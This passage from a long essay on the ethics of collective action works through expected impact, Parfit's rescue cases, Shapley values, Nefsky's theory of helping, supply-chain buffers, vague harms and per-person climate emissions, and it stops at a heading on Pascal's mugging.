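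This cancellation depends on uncertainty about how people will vote, which usually runs to several percentage points however many voters there are. That uncertainty makes the chance of a tie fall in proportion to the number of voters. If every voter tossed a coin, the chance would fall only with the square root of that number, to about 1 in 12,500 with 100 million voters, and a vote would be worth more in a larger country. But a coin-tossing electorate would almost always split within about a hundredth of a percentage point of 50–50, which real electorates don't do.

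The stakes can also grow while the chance of tipping the outcome stays the same. Suppose the winner of an election will decide how much aid to send to a billion people abroad. Because they can't vote, they raise the stakes without making your vote less likely to be decisive. You have more reason to vote than if the election affected only your own country. Research into a cure is similar, because a project's chance of success need not fall as the number of patients rises.

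Your chance of tipping the outcome may fall faster than the stakes rise. Suppose one petition will save a village hall if it gets 1,000 signatures, and another will save ten such halls if it gets 10,000. If you expect each to attract about 1,000 people, you have a real chance of tipping the first and almost none of tipping the second, so you have less reason to sign the second.

If the stakes grow tenfold, your reason to act stays the same if your chance of tipping the outcome falls to a tenth, grows if the chance falls by less than that, and shrinks if it falls by more. The stakes are only what your act could tip, which may be much smaller than the whole problem. The plane, for example, can save only 300 people however far the epidemic spreads.

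Parfit's letter compares two acts that have the same small chance of killing people but differ in how many they could kill. Someone whose act has one chance in a million of killing a single person can perhaps ignore the risk. A nuclear engineer may face the same chance of killing a million people, and few of us think it would be irrational for the engineer to worry. The expected number of deaths is one millionth in the first case and one in the second. According to Parfit, we can usually ignore tiny chances only because most of our acts affect few people.

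An engineer who ignored the chance because it was tiny would be rounding it to zero. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, illustrates the problem with another example. A 0.002 percent chance of a million deaths amounts to 20 expected deaths, so if some convenience is not worth causing 20 deaths, it is not worth that risk either. Some decision theorists defend rules for disregarding chances below a certain size, but such a rule needs its own argument. Having done well enough by ignoring one-in-a-million chances when crossing the road is a poor reason to ignore them when running a reactor.

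## Reasons to take part even if you change nothing

A voter in Oklahoma has perhaps one chance in a billion of deciding a presidential election. A seventy-fifth donor to the plane who knew about the other seventy-four had no chance of changing anything. Expected impact gives the voter a weak reason to act and the donor none. Many people would still say that both took part in something good, and several philosophers have tried to show that this is a reason to act.

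### Shares of a rescue

The simplest attempt to give such a reason is to measure what you achieve by your share of the total. Parfit calls this the Share-of-the-Total View and lists it first among five mistakes in "moral mathematics". He defends marginal difference with two rescue stories, which also show what happens when someone tries to repair the Share-of-the-Total View.

In the First Rescue Mission, four people standing on a platform can lift a hundred trapped miners to safety. You can join them as an unneeded fifth person, or save ten other people on your own. If you count your equal share of the lives saved, joining is worth 20 lives, so you wrongly choose the platform. A defender of this view could subtract the amount by which your joining reduces the other four people's shares. Each of them has a share of 25 lives without you and 20 with you, so you reduce their shares by 4 × 5 =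 20 lives in total. Joining is then worth 20 − 20 = 0, and the revised view correctly implies that you should save the ten.

In the Second Rescue Mission, a hundred people will die unless you and the only three other available rescuers all take part, but you could save fifty people elsewhere instead. Your share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, and joining takes nothing from anyone else's share, so even the revised view implies that you should save the fifty, a net loss of fifty lives. To get the right answer, you also have to count what your joining adds to the others' shares. Each of the three goes from zero to 25, which makes 75, and your own 25 brings the total to 100. But the same calculation credits each of the four rescuers with all hundred lives, so the credit is no longer divided among them, and this second revision has turned each person's share into the marginal difference they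 make.

### Credit and decisions

In *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blogger accuses the philosopher Leif Wenar of repeating Parfit's first mistake. Wenar was criticising William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading effective altruist, for the idea that a donor who pays for bed nets saves a life. He asks whether a donor whose net protects a boy in Malawi from malaria would "really deserve all the credit", since other people invented the net and the boy's mother chose to trust the aid workers who handed it to her.

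The blogger answers that several people can each be responsible for the whole of a result. If two of three judges vote for you in a debate, you would have lost without either vote or without your own performance. Dividing the result among the people involved leads to bad choices. Suppose you can either ask someone to get a friend to pull three children out of ponds, or buy a rope from a vending machine and pull out two children yourself. Three people take part in the first rescue, so your share is one life, while the rope gives you two. Someone who goes by shares buys the rope, and one more child drowns. Dividing credit also makes paying a robot to deliver life-saving medicine twice as good as paying a person, because you would share the credit with the person but not with the robot.

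A commenter on the post objects that Wenar was discussing how to divide credit fairly, not how to decide what to do. Parfit allowed for this difference. Suppose you can save J's life, which someone else will certainly save if you don't, or save K's arm, which nobody else can save. In ordinary speech, saving J's life would be giving the greater benefit. But Parfit says you should ignore that benefit when deciding, and save K's arm.

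The distinction defends Wenar only if the remark is about credit. A donor can admit that the mother deserves more praise, and the boy would still have died without the net. If Wenar means that the donation did less good because other people also contributed, the blogger is right. If Wenar means only that donors shouldn't boast, that doesn't change the advice about where to give.

### The Shapley value

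For dividing credit, there is a better method than counting heads. The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is your average contribution over every order in which the participants could have joined. Imagine them arriving one at a time, and note how much the result improves when you arrive. With n participants, and v(S) for the value that a group S can achieve, the formula is

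Shapley value of person i = sum over every group S without i of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of people in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before you.

Suppose that two people together save two lives and that neither could save anyone alone. If you arrive first, you add nothing, and if you arrive second, you add two lives. Your Shapley value is the average over the two orders, (0 + 2) / 2 = 1 life, and the other person's is the same. But each of you makes a marginal difference of two lives, because neither life is saved if either of you stays at home.

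Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, lists the properties that fix this formula. The values add up to the total, people in equivalent positions get equal amounts, the order in which people actually acted makes no difference, and someone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing. The values can be smaller or larger than the marginal differences:

| Case | Total | Marginal difference of each | Shapley value of each |
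|---|---|---|---|
| Two people who must both act to save two lives | 2 lives | 2 lives | 1 life |
| Newton and Leibniz, if either would have invented calculus without the other | calculus | none | half of calculus |
| A donor, a charity, a charity evaluator and a publicist, who must all act to save a life | 1 life | 1 life | 1/4 of a life |

Sempere also recommends the Shapley value for planning. Alice and Bob each have $1,000. A joint project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, while two smaller projects each cost $1,000 and produce 10 units. If both give to the joint project, each makes a marginal difference of 15, but the world gets only 15. If they fund the two smaller projects, each makes a difference of 10, and the world gets 20. Sempere concludes that people who maximise their marginal difference will choose the joint project, and would do better to maximise their Shapley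 value, which is 7.5 in the joint project and 10 in a smaller one. In a larger version, twenty people can each be indispensable to a project worth 100, or can each do something worth 10 alone, for a total of 200.

But Alice can care about marginal difference without having to choose the joint project. If she expects Bob to fund a small project, she should fund the other one, because half of the joint project is worth nothing. She should choose the joint project only if she expects Bob to choose it whatever she does. They get stuck with the joint project, the worse outcome, only if each expects the other to choose it.

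Parfit calls situations like this co-ordination problems. Chappell gives the example of two surgeons who have lost each other on a railway platform. If both board the first train, they can operate together and save ten passengers. If both board the second, they save two, and on separate trains they save nobody. If both are on the second train, neither could have done better by switching alone, but together they could have saved eight more people. Parfit's solution is to also ask whether you belong to a group that could do better, and to persuade the others if you can. This gives Alice a reason to phone Bob that doesn't depend on a formula.

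The Shapley value is a bad guide when the other people have already committed. If Bob has irrevocably paid for half of the joint project, Alice can produce 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding a small one. Her Shapley value is still 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the small one, so if she follows it, she funds the small one and five units are lost. By the same reasoning, you would leave the Second Rescue Mission, where your Shapley value is 25 lives, to save fifty people alone.

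A defender can have the calculation include what you could do alone, as Sempere does in an example about two foundations. In the Second Rescue Mission, you then add 50 lives if you arrive first, second or third and 100 if you arrive last. The average is 62.5, more than the 50 you could save alone. But this works only because someone has already worked out that the four of you can save at most 100. The other repair is to treat Bob's payment as a given, which leaves Alice as the only participant. Sempere notes that a single participant's Shapley value is the marginal difference.

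The Shapley value also depends on how you count participants. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and reminders sent by a small charity bring in 500,000 more. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all indispensable, the charity's value falls to about 45,000. The reminders have the same effect either way, so a funder who knows that the state will provide the vaccines should use the figure of 500,000.

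### What people do together

Shares and Shapley values both assume that there is some good to divide among individuals. Parfit thinks an act can be right or wrong because of the effects of a set of acts it belongs to. Suppose X and Y shoot you at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed you. Neither makes a marginal difference, because the other's bullet would have killed you anyway. Since they obviously act wrongly, Parfit concludes that this must be because together they kill you.

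This needs a limit on who "they" are. You would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire did not help to kill you. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This works for the two shooters. But suppose five people stand on the miners' platform when four would be enough. The miners die if any two of the five stay away, so there are ten smallest groups instead of one. Parfit admits that the rule needs an addition for such cases.

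Nefsky's more basic objection is that someone whose pint of water makes no difference to the thirsty men can ask why contributing it belongs to the set of acts that relieves them. According to Nefsky, Parfit later conceded that the detailed rules for membership leave out the acts they were meant to include.

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, suggests that an act belongs to the set of acts that together cause a harm because of its own causal connection with that harm. If X and Y both shoot you and either bullet would have been enough to kill you, Y's bullet is still the kind of thing that kills people, and it is one of the causes of your death. So an act can be wrong because of its effects even if it makes no marginal difference, and the argument doesn't require that mere membership in a group matters. This is convincing about bullets, but it is harder to say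 which feature of a single pint of water is supposed to count when the pint is shared among many thirsty people, since it would never relieve anyone's thirst by itself.

### Doing your part

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz explains membership in a joint project by what people intend. If we are building a sandcastle, you take part if you fill a bucket to wet the sand, but not if you fill it to pour over my head. Everyone who intends to do their part in a joint project is one of its authors, and can be accountable for what it causes even if their own act made no difference. Suppose we are having a picnic, and you spread the blanket over a flower bed while I fetch the drinks. I damaged nothing, but I owe the gardener some kind of apology because it was our picnic.

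Nefsky points out that I did nothing wrong at the picnic, so accountability in Kutz's sense is not by itself a reason to have acted differently. One reply is that I couldn't have foreseen the damage, whereas people who join a harmful project know what it will do. Another problem is that drivers don't intend to warm the climate together. But they can join a project to limit the warming, just as people with pints can join a project to relieve thirst.

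That still leaves Nefsky's main objection, the superfluity problem. Telling someone that they would be doing their part doesn't explain why they should pour in a pint that will do no good. If the pint really is useless to the project, it is hard to see how pouring it in could be anyone's part. Kutz sometimes suggests that you can do your part by expressing solidarity, but then, as Nefsky says, you could keep the water and hold up a supportive banner. Nefsky calls this the disconnect problem, because the reason to take part no longer favours the kind of act that would relieve the men if enough people did it.

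Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren try to avoid both problems by leaving intentions out. On their account, you take part if you add to whatever quantity produces the result, such as the water in the cart or the carbon in the air. Nefsky responds with the example of a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. Two starving hikers have no money. One passer-by has five dollars, another has ten, and a third has a quarter. The first two can buy three bars between them, and adding the quarter doesn't buy a fourth. The quarter adds to the money that feeds the hikers, but there seems to be no moral reason to put it in.

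On this account, a whole pint and a single drop also count equally, since both add to the water. Yet the men will stay thirsty if everyone gives only a drop. Wieland later allowed the reason to grow stronger as the group becomes more likely to succeed. Nefsky objects that the reason would then be strongest when success is certain. If a perfectly reliable machine is going to fill the cart whatever anyone does, you surely have less reason to give up your water.

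### Fairness

When people are working together to do something they all ought to do, it seems unfair to leave the work to the others. Garrett Cullity uses this idea to explain why you should contribute even if your contribution makes no difference.

Jonathan Glover objected that fairness matters only when shirking makes things harder for someone. If eight people could push a car up a hill and six are enough, the six have to push harder because two stand by. But "no-one has to vote harder because I do not vote". In the plane case, if the charity returned any surplus to its donors in equal parts, a seventy-fifth gift would make the flight cheaper for the other seventy-four, and fairness would be a good reason to give. If the charity keeps the surplus, the gift saves the other donors nothing.

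Nefsky thinks that this misses Cullity's point, which is that you would be enjoying a pint that others have given up for a shared duty, whether or not giving it up was a greater sacrifice for them. But Cullity's argument has another weakness. In Nefsky's example, one of the people beside the car, Small, is an adult with the muscles of a two-year-old. Small's pushing wouldn't move the car any faster or make the work any easier, so it can hardly be a fair share of the work. A requirement to do your share makes sense only if your act contributes something.

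Someone might answer that thousands of people like Small could move the car together, and that each of them clearly should push then. Nefsky agrees, but thinks this case supports the objection, because we see a duty to push only when we no longer think that each push is useless.

A fairness argument that ignored usefulness would lead to the wrong conclusion. If the only unfairness is that you still have a pint when others don't, you could fix it by pouring yours on the ground. Cullity also accepts that nobody is being unfair until others have started contributing, so the argument gives no one a reason to go first.

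### Helping without making a difference

The difficulties with participation and fairness all come from the assumption that an act that makes no difference must be useless. Nefsky's dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, rejects that assumption. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a Hillary Clinton supporter who sees voting as real progress towards a Clinton victory, though she doesn't imagine that her one vote will decide it. If pressed, she may say instead that she votes out of duty or to show support, but Nefsky thinks her original view was right.

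An act can contribute to a result without helping to bring it about. Suppose you have paid a parking meter until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, and you put in more coins. An officer sees that the meter shows a time later than six and doesn't give you a ticket. Your extra coins are part of the reason, but they were superfluous, because you could not have got a ticket for underpaying.

Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out Nefsky's test as two conditions. An act of some type could help to bring about an outcome if, at the time you act:

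1. the outcome might fail to happen, at least partly because too few people do acts of that type; and
2. the outcome might happen, at least partly because enough people do.

Pouring in a pint passes Nefsky's test while nobody knows whether the cart will get enough water, but fails it if a machine is certain to fill the cart. A gift towards the plane could help only while the charity has fewer than sixty gifts. Unlike Wieland and van Oeveren, Nefsky can therefore explain why it is sensible not to contribute when the outcome is already certain.

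Nefsky suggests that your reason to help is stronger when the outcome matters more, when your contribution is larger, and when the outcome is more uncertain. On this account, the voter in Oklahoma could help, but has much less reason to vote than someone in Pennsylvania.

Fanciullo objects that the test gives you a reason in cases where contributing is pointless. In one example, no one else has water, and a single machine will release either 9,999 pints or none. The men might stay thirsty because the cart gets too little water, so the test seems to imply that your pint could help. Yet your pint would either be lost among 9,999 others or arrive alone, and it seems useless either way. Nefsky could reply that the test refers to acts, and machines don't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines that each control one pint and are exactly as likely as a person to release it. If only acts count,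 you have a good reason to pour alongside people but none to pour alongside these machines, although your water does the same thing in both cases.

A defender of Nefsky could give up the emphasis on acts and accept that you can help the 9,999 machines, which is not a strange thing to say. The single machine is a harder case. A pint seems useless there because the total from other sources can only be nothing or nearly everything. The conditions don't take into account which totals are possible, but expected impact depends on that.

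Asker judges Nefsky's account by the standards Nefsky applies to other people's theories. One is that the reason must favour the kind of act that would succeed if enough people did it. Asker doubts that anyone can say what kind that is. "Pouring in a full pint" excludes someone who pours in nine-tenths of a pint, while "adding water" includes someone who adds a single drop, which was Nefsky's complaint against Wieland and van Oeveren. Nefsky can answer that you have a stronger reason to make a larger contribution. Asker thinks this solves much of the problem, though it doesn't identify the kind of act.

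The other standard is that the reason must not be so weak that a small inconvenience outweighs it. Suppose you stop buying chicken in the hope of closing factory farms. New laws might close them regardless of what shoppers do. Too few people may join you in time, and producers may respond to lower demand by finding other markets or cheaper methods. You then have a small chance of making a small contribution, which by Nefsky's own account is a weak reason. Nefsky criticises expected impact for giving reasons that are too weak in some cases, and the same criticism applies to helping.

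Asker argues that two claims need further argument to be plausible: that an act that makes progress always gives you a substantial reason, however small the contribution, and that any chance of making a difference does, as defenders of expected impact could just as easily say. That seems fair, so helping gives someone facing a vast problem a reason to act, but one that shrinks in much the same way as expected impact does. Asker still thinks that helping explains why people should contribute when the outcome depends mainly on their contributions, as in the desert. Helping would also give each of them a reason if there were no point at which one more pint made any man's thirst less painful, whereas expected impact would give them none.

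## Do small acts really carry their average effect?

In Kagan's butcher shop example, the expected effect of buying a chicken is one chicken, which equals the average effect of all the purchases. This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that your purchase is about as likely as anyone's to land on a threshold. Budolfson argues that this is usually false because buffers, the slack in a system, absorb small changes. The second is that the total harm divides into steps, at least one of which makes things worse. Nefsky argues that some harms may have no such step.

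### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson imagines Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in a basement. They cost almost nothing to make, so he prints 20,000 each month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. So Richard has a threshold, as the butcher does, but a customer who knows these facts can be almost sure that their purchase will not push sales past it. Someone who assumed a one in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000 extra shirts would calculate an expected effect of one shirt, which is far too high.

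Suppose that sales average 15,000, with a standard deviation of 500, so that about 95 percent of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000. If they follow a bell curve, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt this month is about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of your purchase is then

1/80 billion × 5,000 shirts ≈ 0.00000006 shirts

A bell curve is a poor guide to freak months, though, such as one when a celebrity wears the shirt on television. If you think there is a 1 percent chance of such a month, and that sales could then be anything up to 50,000, your chance of triggering the larger print run is about 1 in 5 million. The expected effect is a thousandth of a shirt, which is 16,000 times the earlier figure but still a thousandth of the average effect, so Budolfson is right about Richard.

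Budolfson thinks meat is similar. Some of it goes out of date in a wholesaler's locker or on a supermarket shelf and ends up as dog food, and there is slack of this kind at every stage between the shopper and the farm. Even a little slack, if we can rely on it, makes one purchase very unlikely to affect the farm, just as one vote is very unlikely to matter when a candidate has a modest but certain lead.

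Even if a purchase did raise the price of cattle by a cent, it might have little effect on how many are raised. According to Budolfson, American ranchers who own their land tend to raise as many animals as their budget allows, and they respond to bad conditions by feeding the herd less or slaughtering it early. Ranchers who lease public land usually graze the maximum number that their permits allow.

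Budolfson also claims that turning off your lights has essentially no expected effect on how much power the power stations produce, but this example is weaker. A grid stores little energy, so its operators have to keep generation and consumption in balance from moment to moment. Their control systems may ignore a very small surplus, but small surpluses add up until the systems respond. The grid therefore has thresholds, but nothing that keeps absorbing the power people don't use.

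### What happens to the leftovers

Whether a buffer blocks your effect depends largely on how the seller decides the next order. Richard prints the same number of shirts regardless of sales and sells the leftovers to the neighbour, so one more or one fewer sale doesn't change his next print run. A shop that keeps 50 chickens in reserve and replaces whatever it sold that day also has a buffer, but every purchase changes its next order. If Richard instead printed 5,000 more shirts than his average monthly sales over the past year, he would still have a large buffer, but someone who bought a shirt every month would eventually add one shirt to each month's printing.

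Hedden argues that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them. A purchase is then less likely to cross one, but Hedden expects a correspondingly larger effect when it does. Budolfson denies that the effect grows enough and cites the ranchers as part of the evidence. Hedden replies that the ranchers' case shows only what happens in the short term. On Hedden's account, lower profits this year discourage people from starting to raise cattle, lead some ranchers to switch to sheep, and leave the others with less money to buy feed next year.

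We can use market data to test this for large changes in demand. Suppose that when the price of chicken falls by 1 percent, farmers eventually produce 1 percent fewer birds and shoppers buy 0.5 percent more. If some people then buy 100 fewer chickens, the price drops a little and other shoppers buy about 33 of them, so production falls by about 67. In general, the fall in production as a share of the initial drop in purchases is the supply response divided by the sum of the supply and demand responses, here 1/(1 + 0.5). If other shoppers barely react to a lower price, few of them will buy the chickens you leave behind, and production will fall by more. Budolfson mentions that demand for poultry responds little to price as though this helped the inefficacy argument, but in this calculation it weakens the argument.

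An estimate like this shows that purchases have an effect on average. It doesn't show that yours is typical, which depends on how well you can predict where you stand. Suppose there is a threshold at every 5,000 sales and crossing each one adds 5,000 shirts. The expected effect of one purchase then depends on how accurately you can forecast the month's sales:

| Standard error of your forecast | If you expect sales midway between thresholds | If you expect sales right at a threshold |
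|---|---|---|
| 500 sales | 0.00003 shirts | 4 shirts |
| 1,000 sales | 0.18 shirts | 2 shirts |
| 2,500 sales | 0.99 shirts | 1.01 shirts |

If your sales forecast is typically wrong by at least half the distance between thresholds, the expected effect of one purchase is almost exactly the average effect, whatever sales you predict. For a butcher whose chickens come in crates of 25, a typical error of a dozen chickens is enough. Being unsure where the thresholds are works the same way.

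Hedden thinks this is our situation with meat, since not even industry experts could say where the thresholds for long-run production lie. He allows for an exception when you don't know the thresholds or the level of demand, but do know that someone has arranged to keep them far apart, as Richard has. But Hedden sees little reason to expect this in a market with many independent producers, none of whom controls world production. That seems right for chicken, but less so for a business with one cautious manager and steady customers.

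Your effect also doesn't have to be close to the average to give you a reason. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, as Hedden thinks plausible, then an expected effect of one hundredth of a chicken is enough to count against buying a chicken. Budolfson's conclusion holds only if buffers cut the expected effect to almost nothing.

### When a buffer defeats everyone

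A buffer large enough to absorb one person's act may also absorb the acts of everyone who is willing, as with the 3,000 people who would give up meat when 10,000 were needed. Chappell argues that if enough people are willing, none of them can be confident that the buffer will absorb their efforts. So buffers do not create cases where each person is right to think the act useless even though the group could succeed.

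The argument doesn't cover cases where people have good evidence that too few others will act. Suppose Richard prints 20,000 shirts but would print 15,000 if monthly sales fell below 12,000. Of his usual 15,000 customers, 5,000 would boycott him if they thought it was worthwhile. Each of them may have good evidence that the others will go on buying, perhaps because none of them has heard of a boycott. Each would then be right to expect a lone boycott to achieve nothing, although together they could cut Richard's print run by a quarter. This is a co-ordination problem like Alice's and Bob's. One person quietly not buying a shirt will do nothing, so the useful act is to organise the boycott.

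Charities have buffers too. Nefsky cites Garrett Cullity's description of how a relief agency probably responds to a famine. The agency estimates the need and the money it can raise, decides how far to draw on its reserves, and ships a large quantity of food. A gift of $30 seems very unlikely to change the size of the shipment. But money, unlike chicken, doesn't spoil. If the agency doesn't spend your $30 on this famine, it has $30 more for the next one. The gift would be lost only if the agency's spending never depended on its reserves, or if another funder gave less because you gave.

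To tell whether a buffer blocks small contributions in a particular system, you need to know how the people in charge set the next order or budget, how far apart the thresholds are, and how accurately anyone can predict the total. If the surplus carries over, or the next order depends on past sales, small changes usually have an effect eventually.

### Beans, pain and vague boundaries

A pint of water poured into Parfit's cart does reach the thirsty men, but it may be too little to make any of them better off. According to Budolfson, an example in Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) inspired Parfit's cases. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit takes one person's bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits later have moral doubts, so on their next raid each of them takes one bean from every bowl.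 The villagers go just as hungry and each bandit again gets a hundred beans, but now every bandit can say that nobody will notice the loss of a single bean.

Glover rejects this excuse with a principle of divisibility. Where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice still does a fraction of the harm. If it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each does a hundredth of that harm.

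This principle gives every bean the average effect, but some beans may matter more than others. Losing one from a full bowl may do almost no harm, while losing one when you have ten left may do more. The harms must still add up to the harm of losing lunch, unless a hundred losses can together do harm although none of them makes anything worse. Kagan says that is impossible, but Nefsky thinks it may be possible.

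Kagan imagines asking a torture victim, at each setting of a machine with a thousand steps, whether they are in pain. At setting 0 the victim is in no pain and says so. If each setting felt no different from the one before, the victim would have to keep giving the same answer, even at setting 1,000, which is agony. So the answer must change somewhere, and Kagan concludes that the victim perceives a difference at that step. The change may be slight, such as a confident "no" becoming a hesitant one. Kagan adds that someone who can't tell setting 66 from 67 by comparing them directly might still notice a difference by comparing each with setting 0.

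Nefsky replied in 2011 that Kagan was too quick to dismiss the sorites (heap) paradox. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one, yet a million grains are a heap. Perhaps harms work the same way. There may be no sharp boundary between a fish population that can replenish itself and one that can't, and so no particular fish whose capture ruins the lake.

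Nefsky also describes a meter that registers only whole kilovolts. You raise the voltage a nanovolt at a time, and near one kilovolt the reading jumps from 0 to 1. Because the meter is imprecise, a small disturbance probably made it jump at that moment, and it would have jumped without your last nanovolt. This weakens Kagan's argument, because a passing distraction might likewise make a victim answer differently at settings 66 and 67. A change in the answer therefore does not prove that the extra current made the pain feel worse.

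Chappell responds to both examples in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). To use small numbers, suppose that a meter jumps at 1,000 units, that you have added 970, and that a disturbance adds another 40. Your last unit made no difference. But with the same disturbance, the meter would have jumped at 960 units and not at 959, so there was still a threshold. Because disturbances move the threshold, you can't tell in advance whether your unit will make a difference, and expected impact is designed for that kind of uncertainty.

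Chappell argues that in the fish case only our word "healthy" is vague. The lake contains a definite number of fish, which will have a definite number of offspring. As more are caught, the population's prospects gradually worsen, and at some point we stop calling it healthy. Chappell thinks pain is graded in the same way. A commenter argues that some things that matter may really be vague. If two people are each owed half of a million gallons of water and one receives an extra drop, this doesn't seem even slightly unfair, which suggests that fairness requires only rough equality. Chappell finds this a better example of vagueness than pain, but suggests that perfect equality might still be very slightly fairer.

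Hedden's argument, unlike Kagan's, does not rely on what the victim notices. If one person is exactly as tall as a second, and the second is exactly as tall as a third, the first is exactly as tall as the third. The same holds for "exactly as painful as", so if every setting were exactly as painful as the one before it, setting 1,000 would be exactly as painful as setting 0. But setting 1,000 is more painful, so at least one step makes the pain worse, whether or not the victim can tell. The same does not hold for "feels indistinguishable from", because many differences that are too small to detect can add up to one that is easy to detect.

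This seems to be the best of these arguments. Someone who rejects it can say that a difference in pain matters only if the sufferer can detect it, but then has to explain why a person's pain would matter less because they are bad at comparing sensations. Hedden accepts one limit to the argument, which is that two outcomes can be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal, as two very different careers might be. A series of outcomes could then get worse overall even though none was worse than the one before. Hedden argues that on one attractive theory of how to choose between such outcomes, it would still usually be wrong to contribute to the harm.

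The dispute continues. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) judges that Nefsky has found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but has not shown that its conclusion is false. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* holds that some cases really have no sharp cutoff, and suggests that there may be no fact of the matter about whether one contribution plays any causal role.

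The futility argument might fail even if there is no fact about which acts make a difference. Nye argues in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?* that philosophers have already extended expected-value reasoning to situations in which the facts are indeterminate. The torture machine shows how this could work. Suppose there is no fact about which of the thousand turns make the pain worse. Whichever turns we count as making it worse, the increases in pain must add up to the same agony, so a torturer who is equally likely to be making any of the turns has the same expected effect.

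Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, objects that Parfit's cases all involve pain, whereas the typical imperceptible harm is something like a low dose of a dangerous chemical. She suggests treating such harms as risks. We know how likely a given exposure to vinyl chloride is to cause liver cancer, although we can't say for certain that it caused any particular case. The useful evidence about Kagan's smokestacks would therefore come from dose-response studies, which test whether the body can repair all the damage below a certain dose, and so has a buffer, or whether every molecule adds to the risk.

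### One person's emissions

Both disputes arise over greenhouse gases, and some philosophers have nevertheless put numbers on one person's contribution. Nye reports that John Nolt estimated the lifetime emissions of an average American at 1,840 tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent, and their expected harm as the death or severe suffering of one or two people. Avram Hiller used the lower figure of one life to estimate the harm of a single drive. Taking a life to be 80 years, the same rate gives:

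| Source | Emissions | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| A 40 km Sunday drive | 14.1 kg | 5.4 hours of life |
| A return flight across a continent | 1 tonne | 16 days of life |
| An average American's lifetime | 1,840 tonnes | 1 life |

The rate is high. Applied to the roughly 50 billion tonnes the world emits in a year, it implies about 27 million deaths for each year of emissions. More importantly, these figures assume that small acts have their average effect. Hiller multiplies the total harm by the drive's share of total emissions, reasoning that nothing we know makes one emission more likely than another of the same size to cross a threshold. So the figures can't be used to refute Budolfson and Nefsky.

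The philosopher John Broome gives a reason to think the assumption is roughly correct. A storm does harm only if the water rises above the flood defences, and each increase in greenhouse gas adds slightly to the rain. Your emissions may not cause any particular flood, but they stay in the air for centuries and have countless chances to trigger harm. Broome therefore thinks it extraordinarily unlikely that a lifetime's emissions will do no harm.

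Nefsky reports Budolfson's objection that if a single drive takes the atmosphere over some threshold, other people's emissions would have done so an instant later anyway, so the drive changes only the timing. Broome replies that because the weather is chaotic, even a tiny change in timing can alter where a storm strikes or how severe it is. Nefsky answers that such a change is as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, so the chances cancel out. Morgan-Knapp and Goodman think the chances don't quite cancel, because the extra gas slightly favours worse outcomes.

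A rough calculation supports Morgan-Knapp and Goodman. The world emits the drive's 14.1 kg in about nine microseconds, so if the drive only changes the timing, it brings each further level of warming forward by that much. If storms at one such level kill 100,000 more people a year than at the level before it, nine more microseconds there means about 0.00000003 extra deaths on average, whichever storms the chaos produces. The other levels add harm in the same way.

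The climate has a buffer too, since oceans and forests take up about half of the carbon dioxide that people emit. But they absorb part of every tonne. To make one drive harmless, they would have to absorb all of the first few billion tonnes and none of the rest. The size of the total harm, and how much of it lies in the distant future, are therefore less certain than whether a single drive contributes to it.

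### Ms. Lavish and Ms. Green

Nefsky thinks that even if a drive has a small expected harm, expected impact is the wrong basis for an obligation. In Nefsky's example, Ms. Lavish heats an indoor pool, flies away for weekends, and takes her SUV out most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny apartment without air conditioning, nearly always walks, cycles or takes the bus, and occasionally drives an old Camry to the woods for a hike. Nefsky stipulates that one of Green's drives produces the same emissions and gives the same pleasure as one of Lavish's.

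The two trips then have the same expected value. If the expected harm is too small to outweigh the pleasure, neither trip is wrong, and nor are the hundreds of others Lavish takes. If it does outweigh the pleasure, Green's one trip is wrong too. Nefsky finds both conclusions equally implausible.

A defender of expected impact can say that Lavish still behaves much worse than Green. On Hiller's figures, 50 years of weekly drives take about 580 days of life from other people, while one drive a year over the same period takes about 11. Nefsky answers that Green isn't doing anything even slightly wrong. Allowing everyone to give some extra weight to their own pleasures doesn't help either, since that would excuse both drives or neither.

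Nefsky suggests that our obligation is to keep our emissions low enough over time. On this view, Lavish fails to meet the obligation and Green succeeds, although no single drive need be wrong. An obligation to buy fair-trade coffee could work the same way, allowing an occasional cup of ordinary coffee. Nefsky leaves open how much is enough.

This is a problem for expected impact as an account of duty, but it gives little support to the futility argument. Nefsky allows that Green may have a climate-related reason not to drive to the woods, and denies only that she must act on it. Someone who wonders whether there is any point in taking the bus can accept that the point is equally small for both women on each occasion.

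Many vegetarians who want to prevent animal suffering never buy meat but are comfortable flying for a holiday. Nefsky doubts that they have compared the expected harms. She suspects they treat the two acts differently because burning a little fuel feels almost certain to change nothing, while buying a chicken doesn't.

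## Whether very small chances of making a difference may be ignored

Someone can accept the calculations about chickens, votes and Sunday drives and still think that a chance of one in several million should count for nothing. The expected-impact reply gives every chance its full weight, however small. Parfit's example of the nuclear engineer shows how ignoring very small chances can go wrong, but philosophers also have an example of how always giving them full weight can go wrong.

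### Pascal's mugging

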